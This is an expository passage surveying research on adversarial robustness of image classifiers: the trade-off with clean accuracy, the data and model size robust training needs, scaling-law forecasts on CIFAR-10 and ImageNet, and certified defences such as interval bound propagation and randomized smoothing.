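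Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem does not apply to separated classes, because the normal distributions in their example overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. But Yang and colleagues' proof assumes access to every possible picture in each class, while their measurements of separation cover only the pictures in the datasets. Separation is also a weak condition, because two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 16 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 values, whatever they show. The result makes it unlikely that the classes overlap too much for robust classification, but it does not show that a network can learn the right boundary from 50,000 examples.

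Yang and colleagues' training runs suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was both accurate and robust on its training pictures, classifying 99.8% correctly when they were unaltered and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test pictures, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell less, from 100% on training pictures to 93.8% on test pictures.

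Lack of smoothness does not seem to explain the difference in accuracy. The output of a TRADES network with β = 6 changed about 33 times less than an ordinary network's for the same change in the input, yet the TRADES network's clean accuracy was only 84.5%.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout during training, so that the network would rely less on quirks of individual pictures. With TRADES at β = 3, this raised both clean and robust accuracy, but clean accuracy stayed below that of ordinary training. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with a best of 96.7% from ordinary training, and robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4%, still more than seven points below ordinary training, and robust accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.0%.

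### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial training to make networks more accurate on ordinary pictures. Their method, AdvProp, changes batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. Adversarial and ordinary pictures produce different averages and spreads, so those computed from a mixture fit neither kind well. AdvProp trains on both kinds but uses separate normalisation layers for each, sharing the rest of the network.

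AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which contains pictures with blur, noise and other common kinds of damage. The larger EfficientNet-B8, also trained with AdvProp, reached 85.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for a network trained without extra data.

AdvProp shows that training on adversarial examples need not lower clean accuracy. The method aims for accuracy on clean pictures and drops the adversarial normalisation layers after training, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). Its results therefore don't show that a network can resist attacks without losing accuracy. Good results on blurred and noisy pictures are not evidence of robustness against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

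The improvement also takes a lot of computation. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, repeated the method on a 50-layer network. Each picture needed seven passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Five were for the attack, one was for training on the adversarial version and one was for training on the original. They also compared versions of the method that used different amounts of computation.

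| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 1× |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0% | 7× |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, fewer epochs | 66.8% | 1× |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 77.5% | 3× |
| Fast AdvProp | 76.5% | 1× |

Fast AdvProp attacks only some of the pictures and reuses the attack's gradients to update the network, much as Shafahi and colleagues' free training does. This reduced the gain to 0.3 points but removed the extra computation. Training with the one-step attack gave higher accuracy on ordinary pictures than training with the five-step attack, but did worse on the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C.

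### A loss that depends on the attack

Whether robustness lowers accuracy may depend on which changes the attacker can make. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues studied linear classifiers in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024). The features in their model come in groups, some of which predict the label better than others and some of which are easier to attack. They derived exact formulas for the clean and robust error when the numbers of features and training examples are both very large. In this model, a defender can protect the classifier against changes in some directions without losing accuracy, but protecting it in other directions lowers accuracy. The result is consistent with both Tsipras and colleagues' example, in which robustness and accuracy conflict, and cases in which they don't. However, a linear model can't be used to estimate how much of the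 accuracy loss on photographs is avoidable.

For someone choosing between existing networks, the loss matters most when attacks are rare. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary street signs, so its designer may prefer the more accurate network and give up robustness. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Their ordinary wide network had a clean accuracy of 95.3%. Suppose that it gets every attacked picture wrong, and that attackers alter a share q of all pictures. It then makes as many mistakes as the TRADES network with β = 1 when

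95.3(1 − q) = 88.6(1 − q) + 49.1q,

which gives q ≈ 12%. For β = 6, the figure is about 15%. If attacks are less common than this, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, though, and a defender who expects attackers to choose the most damaging moment would accept the loss of accuracy at a much lower rate of attack.

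## How much more data and model size does robustness need?

Robust networks need more training data and more weights than ordinary ones. One sign is the wide gap that Yang and colleagues found between robust accuracy on training and test pictures. Extra pictures, even unlabelled ones, narrow this gap, and larger networks help too. On CIFAR-10, however, the gains get smaller as the scale increases.

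### One example or many

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared ordinary and robust learning on artificial data. Each input x has d values and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The rule for generating inputs is

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is a hidden list of d numbers with a typical size of 1, and g is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so it can drown out the signal in any single value.

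One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner stores w = yx and labels each new input x′ with the sign of w · x′. The hidden pattern θ contributes θ · θ = d to the size of this dot product, because all d terms have the same sign. The noise in the two inputs contributes only about σ²√d, because most of it cancels out. This is a small fraction of d if σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4).

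An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every value of x′ against the sign of the matching value in w. This reduces the correct label's lead by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). After one example, w is mostly noise, so the reduction is roughly εσd, which can easily exceed d. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in w shrinks by a factor of √n, and so does the damage. The damage stays below d when

n > ε²σ², which is of the order of ε²√d.

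Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times this number of examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy when ε is at most ¼. When ε is below ¼d^(−1/4), one example is still enough. This threshold is about 0.047 for d = 784 and 0.034 for d = 3,072, on a scale where the hidden pattern has typical size 1.

They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, average robust accuracy can barely exceed the 50% that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. A learner with few examples can estimate each θᵢ only roughly, because the noise hides most of it. An attacker can cancel these estimates within the budget, leaving the learner with no evidence about the label. The log d factor arises because even the largest of the d estimates must fit within the budget.

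The theorems leave some constants unspecified, so they do not show how many images MNIST or CIFAR-10 needs. They do show how the requirement ε²√d scales, and the table sets it to 1 for an input the size of an MNIST digit.

| Values per input | Budget ε | Budget 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 1 | 4 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 2.0 | 7.9 |

Doubling the budget therefore has a larger effect than moving from digits to small colour photographs. The scaling may differ for real images, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, whereas the model treats all d values as independent.

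In this model, a classifier that uses the true θ is both accurate and robust, and a learner can find that classifier with enough examples. In Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, more data could not raise the limit on robust accuracy.

### Why MNIST needs less

The requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1 and matches a hidden pattern for its class slightly more often than not. As in the first model, one example can give 99% clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust.

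A simple non-linear step removes the difference. The classifier first replaces every value of 0 or more with +1 and every negative value with −1. If an attacker lowers a value from +1 to 0.7, this step restores it to +1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change the result, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy and one example is enough for both.

MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known, with no other change to the design or training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had learned similar thresholds without having them built in.

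Thresholding protects specifically against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the allowed change on a few pixels and push them across the threshold, which may partly explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search broke that network. Thresholding would also erase much of a colour photograph, whose values are spread over the whole range. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

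The experiments on photographs fit this account. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network that classified nearly all its training pictures correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was 47%, about 50 points lower. On MNIST, robust accuracy was similar on training and test pictures. As the training set of house-number photographs from SVHN grew, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

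Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and likewise conclude that robust models need more examples, especially when inputs have many values. They point out that most of the proofs assume very simple data, so the agreement among them is little help in working out exactly how many examples photographs require.

### Pictures without labels

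Labelling pictures by hand is slow, but most of the extra pictures do not need it. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) observe that robustness mostly requires a network's answer to stay the same near each picture, which can be checked without knowing the correct answer. An ordinary network, though easy to fool, is also accurate enough to supply usable labels.

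Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

In Schmidt and colleagues' first model, a simple version of this provably needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning does. The total number of inputs is larger than with full labelling by a constant factor, which is 72 in the proofs but may be smaller in truth. Irrelevant inputs are a greater problem. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so has to collect four times as many in all.

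For CIFAR-10, they used a classifier to select 500,000 suitable pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. The table gives each network's accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack they tried on it.

| Training | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 50,000 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 50,000 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
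| Robust self-training | 550,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 550,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Using eleven times as many pictures raised TRADES's robust accuracy by 7.1 points and also raised its clean accuracy. The last row shows that extra data gave no robustness without adversarial training. Another group's network, first trained adversarially on a larger labelled dataset, reached 57.4%, so the unlabelled pictures did better than labelled ones from a different source. On RobustBench, the network from robust self-training scores 59.53% under AutoAttack, three points below the original figure but still clearly above the TRADES result.

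Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 extra house-number pictures from the SVHN dataset, with their labels removed, to 73,000 labelled ones. This raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on the kind of robustness tested. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

### Larger networks

More data helps only if the network can fit it. An ordinary classifier has to put each training picture on the correct side of a boundary, but a robust one also has to put every permitted variation of that picture on the same side. The boundary has to bend around all these variations, which may take a more complicated function.

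Mądry and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The smallest had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers, which roughly quadruples the number of weights each time. Their main MNIST network is four doublings larger than the smallest, so it has about 256 times as many weights. For CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide.

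The smallest networks could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every picture the same label. No attack can change that label, and a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of only log 10 ≈ 2.3. An accurate but fragile network can have a much higher loss under attack, which is the loss that adversarial training minimises. Larger networks avoided this failure, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as they grew. Size also gave ordinarily trained networks some resistance to one-step attacks, but PGD still fooled them easily.

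Larger networks also tend to be more robust among published ImageNet models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks trained against three-step PGD at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, a network with 44.5 million weights had 42.2% accuracy, and one with 86.6 million had 49.7%. Two networks with almost 200 million weights each had 60.1% and 62.3%. The networks also differ in design and training schedule, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone.

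Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for similar trends in 36 networks, but used attacks that need no access to the network and have no limit on the size of the change, including coloured masks, blur and artistic restyling. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4. The larger networks tended to have more training data, so these simple fits do not fully separate the two effects. Some networks trained on carefully selected pictures also resisted the attacks better than others trained on far larger collections. Because these attacks make visible changes, the results do not show how much data or size would help against PGD.

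### A formula for data and size

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured both effects together on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million pictures from image generators. Most runs showed each picture to the network only once, so that a larger dataset always meant new pictures. They then fitted the formula

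L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

L is the loss on test pictures, combining errors with and without an attack. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training pictures.

B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated pictures, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. At an FID of 1.76, close to the best used, E′ is 0.56. At an FID of zero, the formula gives an E′ of 0.48, so even perfect pictures would leave most of the remaining loss.

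Computation limits N and D together, because training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The usual rule for language models is 6 × N × D. The multiplier is much higher here because the network applies each weight at many positions in a picture and a ten-step attack precedes every update. Training a network with 100 million weights on 100 million pictures takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. With good pictures, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at nearly the same rate, so 100 times the computation is best used on about 9 times as many weights and 11 times as many pictures.

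Earlier record-setting networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. The previous design had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with 79 million weights and the same amount of training computation. They trained their best network on a mix of the real training set and 300 million different synthetic images, using over 10²¹ operations. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

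The formula also predicts diminishing returns from much larger training runs. At an FID of 1.76, 10²⁵ operations would reduce the loss to 0.61, close to the 0.56 that no amount of scaling can remove. Even with perfect pictures, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching about the level the researchers estimated for people would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than 10²¹. They estimated that this would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time 3,000 years.

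That last figure is a long extrapolation from one family of networks on one dataset. Two ways of estimating the limit gave similar values, and the formula correctly predicted results for two sets of generated pictures left out of the fit. But a different network design or training method could change the constants, and the researchers recommend looking for one instead of simply scaling up.

### When the attack changes the picture's label

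A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer showed the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered versions. A picture counted as valid if two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

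By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a different animal. The others showed nothing recognisable. Assuming people would correctly classify every picture the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's predicted limit. Without the invalid pictures, the estimate for people rises to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

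The "about 10%" usually given for invalid pictures is really the average human error rate. The stricter count is 727 in 10,000, or 7.3%, and people made some of the other errors on pictures they had also found hard before the attack. The study had only three human participants, all on the research team.

These results show that a change within the usual budget of 8/255 can alter a CIFAR-10 picture's true label. The bird pictures that Ilyas and colleagues altered still looked like birds, but those changes were made to fool an ordinary network. A robust network ignores many faint patterns, so an attacker has to change features that people also use.

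The human figure also does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attacker designed every change to fool the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool people. Such a search might find more pictures that people would label differently after a change, which would put the limit for a classifier that agrees with people below 90%.

A network can have high robust accuracy without agreeing with people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently choose different labels. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because choosing one network's label meant rejecting the other's. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the rest, but none did.

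The more informative test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were meant to be difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

### Has the forecast held?

By late 2026, the CIFAR-10 record had risen only slightly, and not through scaling. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% by modifying a network after training. The method removes small variations around the average of each internal feature, which weakens adversarial changes more than it weakens useful information. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that this was still the top result on RobustBench in July 2026.

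In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% by replacing its last step with a comparison between each picture's features and a typical example of each class. The test used a set of attacks designed for this defence, so the result is not directly comparable with the RobustBench score. The typical examples depend partly on the other pictures being classified at the same time, which obscures the gradients. Wang found that the apparent robustness of a simpler version came only from gradient masking, so other researchers need to test the final version.

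On ImageNet, scaling brought a much larger gain. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points using a very large network and DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion pictures from the web. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on pictures 84 pixels wide, which have about one seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel-wide ones. The network trained on more than five billion samples, counting repeats.

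| Approach | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network, with small feature variations removed | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| The same network, with a new last step | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| Best ImageNet network on RobustBench | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Training on billions of web samples | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

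The ImageNet network in the last row, Wang and colleagues' largest, scores nearly nine points higher than the one Bunzel lists as the RobustBench leader. The public ranking, whose newest entries date from 2024, is therefore an incomplete guide to the best results.

The forecast for CIFAR-10 has held so far, since no result is close to 90%. But the later gains came from altering a finished network, and a demanding test of the forecast would take a training run many times larger than 10²¹ operations. The ImageNet result shows that scaling can still bring large gains when real photographs are plentiful. It does not contradict the forecast, because the formula describes a different dataset, budget and type of network. Nobody knows how large the gains on ImageNet could be, partly because nobody has measured how many ImageNet pictures lose their original label at 4/255.

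## What does a proven guarantee of robustness cost?

A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters a network's answer on a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can be too low because a method may miss a proof that exists.

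A network can withstand a strong attack on an image and still be vulnerable to another perturbation within the same limit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, at ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search within the same ε found a perturbed version that the network classified as a 2.

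A certificate covers only the stated norm and budget, so a network with a certificate for ℓ∞ changes may still fail when an attacker rotates the picture. It also proves only that the network's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses certificates to screen inputs whose correct labels are unknown. A system that rejects every picture without a certificate will catch every adversarial example made within the budget from a correctly classified picture, but it will also reject some harmless pictures.

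### Checking every case

An exact verifier either proves that an input is robust or returns an adversarial example. The ReLU units make this difficult. Each one is either active (it passes on a positive input) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network is a linear function, and the verifier can use standard linear programming to check whether any permitted change to the input produces a wrong label. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

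Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and built a solver that in practice avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive units. The solver temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same unit five times. Often it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

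Katz et al. tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and 4 hours at 0.1. Checking one broader safety property of a single network took 50 hours and about 548,000 case splits. Some other checks ran out of time.

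Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reached much larger networks by settling as many units as possible beforehand. They first compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each unit's input x. If both limits have the same sign, the unit's state is fixed. Otherwise they add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and describe the unit's output y by

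y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. Only these undecided units can multiply the number of cases. The table shows the effect on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The first two networks have the same design. "Against a bound" refers to Wong and Kolter's training method.

| Training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs, on average | Mean time per digit |
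|---|---|---|---|
| Against a bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Against a bound, larger network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |

The adversarially trained network took nearly 40 times as long to verify as its twin, and the solver still reached its 20-minute limit on some digits, so the proven error rate was a range, from 4.2% to 7.2%. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 pictures. At 8/255, verification took only 15 seconds per picture, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of them. Exact verification scaled to this size because this network, too, was trained against a bound, which made it easy to verify. That training greatly reduced its accuracy, leaving a clean accuracy of 27.1% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

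Exact answers also show how much PGD misses. On one MNIST network trained against a bound, PGD found an error rate of 4.1% at ε = 0.1, while the true rate was 4.4%. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD found 39.2% and the true rate was at least 49.0%. On an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, PGD found 9.0% and the true rate was 9.7%. These results fit the earlier evidence that PGD comes close to the best attack on networks trained to resist it, but they give less reason to trust PGD on other networks.

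### Training against a bound

Adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. If that upper bound is low enough, no permitted change to the input can alter the network's answer.

The simplest way to get an upper limit is to replace each pixel with an interval and carry the intervals through the network. Suppose that two pixels both have the value 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The next layer has two units,

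h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the correct label leads the only other label by h₁ − h₂ − 0.65. At the original picture the lead is 1 − 0 − 0.65 = 0.35.

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which the ReLU cuts to between 0 and 0.2. The worst ends of these intervals give a lead of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.05, which is negative, so there is no certificate.

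No permitted picture produces this result. h₁ is 0.8 only when both pixels are 0.4, which makes h₂ zero, and h₂ is 0.2 only when the pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, which makes h₁ equal to 1. The lowest lead an attacker can achieve is 0.15. The intervals are too wide because they treat the two units as independent, although both depend on the same pixels. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer.

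Wong and Kolter use a tighter limit. For an undecided unit, they draw a straight line between the ReLU's outputs at the two ends of its input interval, and allow any output between that line and the ReLU's true output. In the example this gives h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, so the limit on h₂ depends on the pixels again.

| Method | Lowest possible lead | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | No |
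| Wong and Kolter's limit | 0.05 | Yes |
| Exact, with one case for each state of h₂ | 0.15 | Yes |

Computing the tighter limit takes roughly one forward pass for every input value and one more for every undecided unit. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST took five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, the network's certified error was 5.8% and its clean error was 1.8%, compared with 1.1% after ordinary training. The same method could not certify any images for the ordinary network, so that network's certified error was 100%.

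Gowal and colleagues went back to plain intervals, which take only two extra passes. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with intervals, 8.5 with PGD-7 and 120 with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. They raised ε slowly from zero to keep training stable. Intervals give a looser limit, but they led to higher certified accuracy in most of the tests because training moved the network towards weights for which intervals are accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified error was 68.4% with intervals alone, and a far slower exact solver lowered it only to 68.0%.

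The table compares their networks with adversarially trained ones at the same ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Intervals | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.3% | 96.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 84.5% | 58.0% | – |
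| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 47.0% | – |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Intervals | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial | 48.5% | 30.0% | – |

A dash means that Gowal and colleagues could prove nothing useful about the network. The adversarial result at 8/255 is for Mądry and colleagues' larger network under a weaker, 20-step attack. The interval-trained network kept 39.9% accuracy under that attack. So about 7 of the 15 points between 47.0% and 32.0% are the difference between the two networks under the same attack, and the other 8 are the difference between the interval-trained network's accuracy under that attack and the accuracy the verifier could prove.

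Interval training is faster than adversarial training and its certificates take almost no time to compute, so its main drawback is lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network misclassifies half of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. On MNIST the loss is small, and the certified accuracy of 92.0% is higher than the 88.1% that Mądry and colleagues' published network kept under the best attacks. The ImageNet network, with 1.8 million units, was the largest anyone had trained this way, but its certified accuracy of 6.1% at one brightness step is too low to be of much practical use.

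### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's internals. Their defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the share of votes by much. If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other label has at most p_B, then no change shorter than

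R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

in ℓ2 length can alter the vote. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as they do in practice, simplifies this to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that matches the observed vote shares but loses votes fastest under the attacker's change. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. After a change of length d, the winning label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is below R. The same flat-boundary calculation links adversarial examples to errors under noise, but here it gives a guarantee for any classifier. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

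Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". The true probability of that label might be slightly below 0.9, so the defender uses 0.897, a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) ≈ 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265 ≈ 0.63.

Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9. With 1,000 copies, the radius is 1.2. Certifying larger changes takes many more copies or more noise. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 copies per picture for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which saves time but reduces the largest radius it can certify.

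Smoothing works with a network of any size or design, and Cohen and colleagues applied it to a standard 50-layer network on full-size ImageNet pictures. The network needs only ordinary training with noise added to the pictures. The table gives three of their results.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
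| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

At a radius of 2, certified accuracy was 19%. More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy on clean images. An ordinary network of this design classifies about 76% of them correctly.

Certifying each picture also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying the whole validation set of 50,000 pictures would take 64 days on one processor. They certified a sample of 500. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of pictures.

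A radius of 3 is enough to turn nine pixel values from black to white. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 3/√150,528 ≈ 0.0077, just under 2/255. Adversarially trained networks with 50 layers kept about 43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, compared with the 12% that smoothing guarantees. This comparison understates the strength of smoothing, because its guarantee also covers many changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

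On CIFAR-10, where both methods could run, smoothing certified more images under the ℓ2 norm than training against a bound did at all but the smallest radii, even with the same small network. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to training against the bound, which pushes many of the network's weights to zero.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on ℓ∞ certificates combines adversarial and interval training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that PGD training alone produces accurate networks that are hard to verify, while interval training alone constrains the network too much. Tighter bounds don't solve the problem, possibly because they make the training objective less continuous and so harder to minimise. Their method trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one on PGD examples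 and adds an interval term to keep it verifiable. It improved on earlier methods for ReLU networks by only 0.37 percentage points on average. SortNet, a different kind of network, still does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

This suggests that the gap at 8/255 has widened since 2018. The best accuracy under attack has risen from 47% to about 75%, so certified accuracy would have needed to rise from 32% to about 60% for the gap to stay the same. That is very unlikely, given gains of a fraction of a percentage point per method.

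For the ℓ2 norm, many researchers now combine smoothing with the denoising step of diffusion purification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a pretrained diffusion model cleans each noisy copy of the input before an existing classifier labels it. This avoids training a network on noisy pictures, but every copy has to go through a large image generator. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) retrains the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful mistakes, which raises certified accuracy at larger radii. The trade-off with clean accuracy remains. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), taking five votes instead of one for each prediction raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, though the test used only 250 ImageNet pictures.

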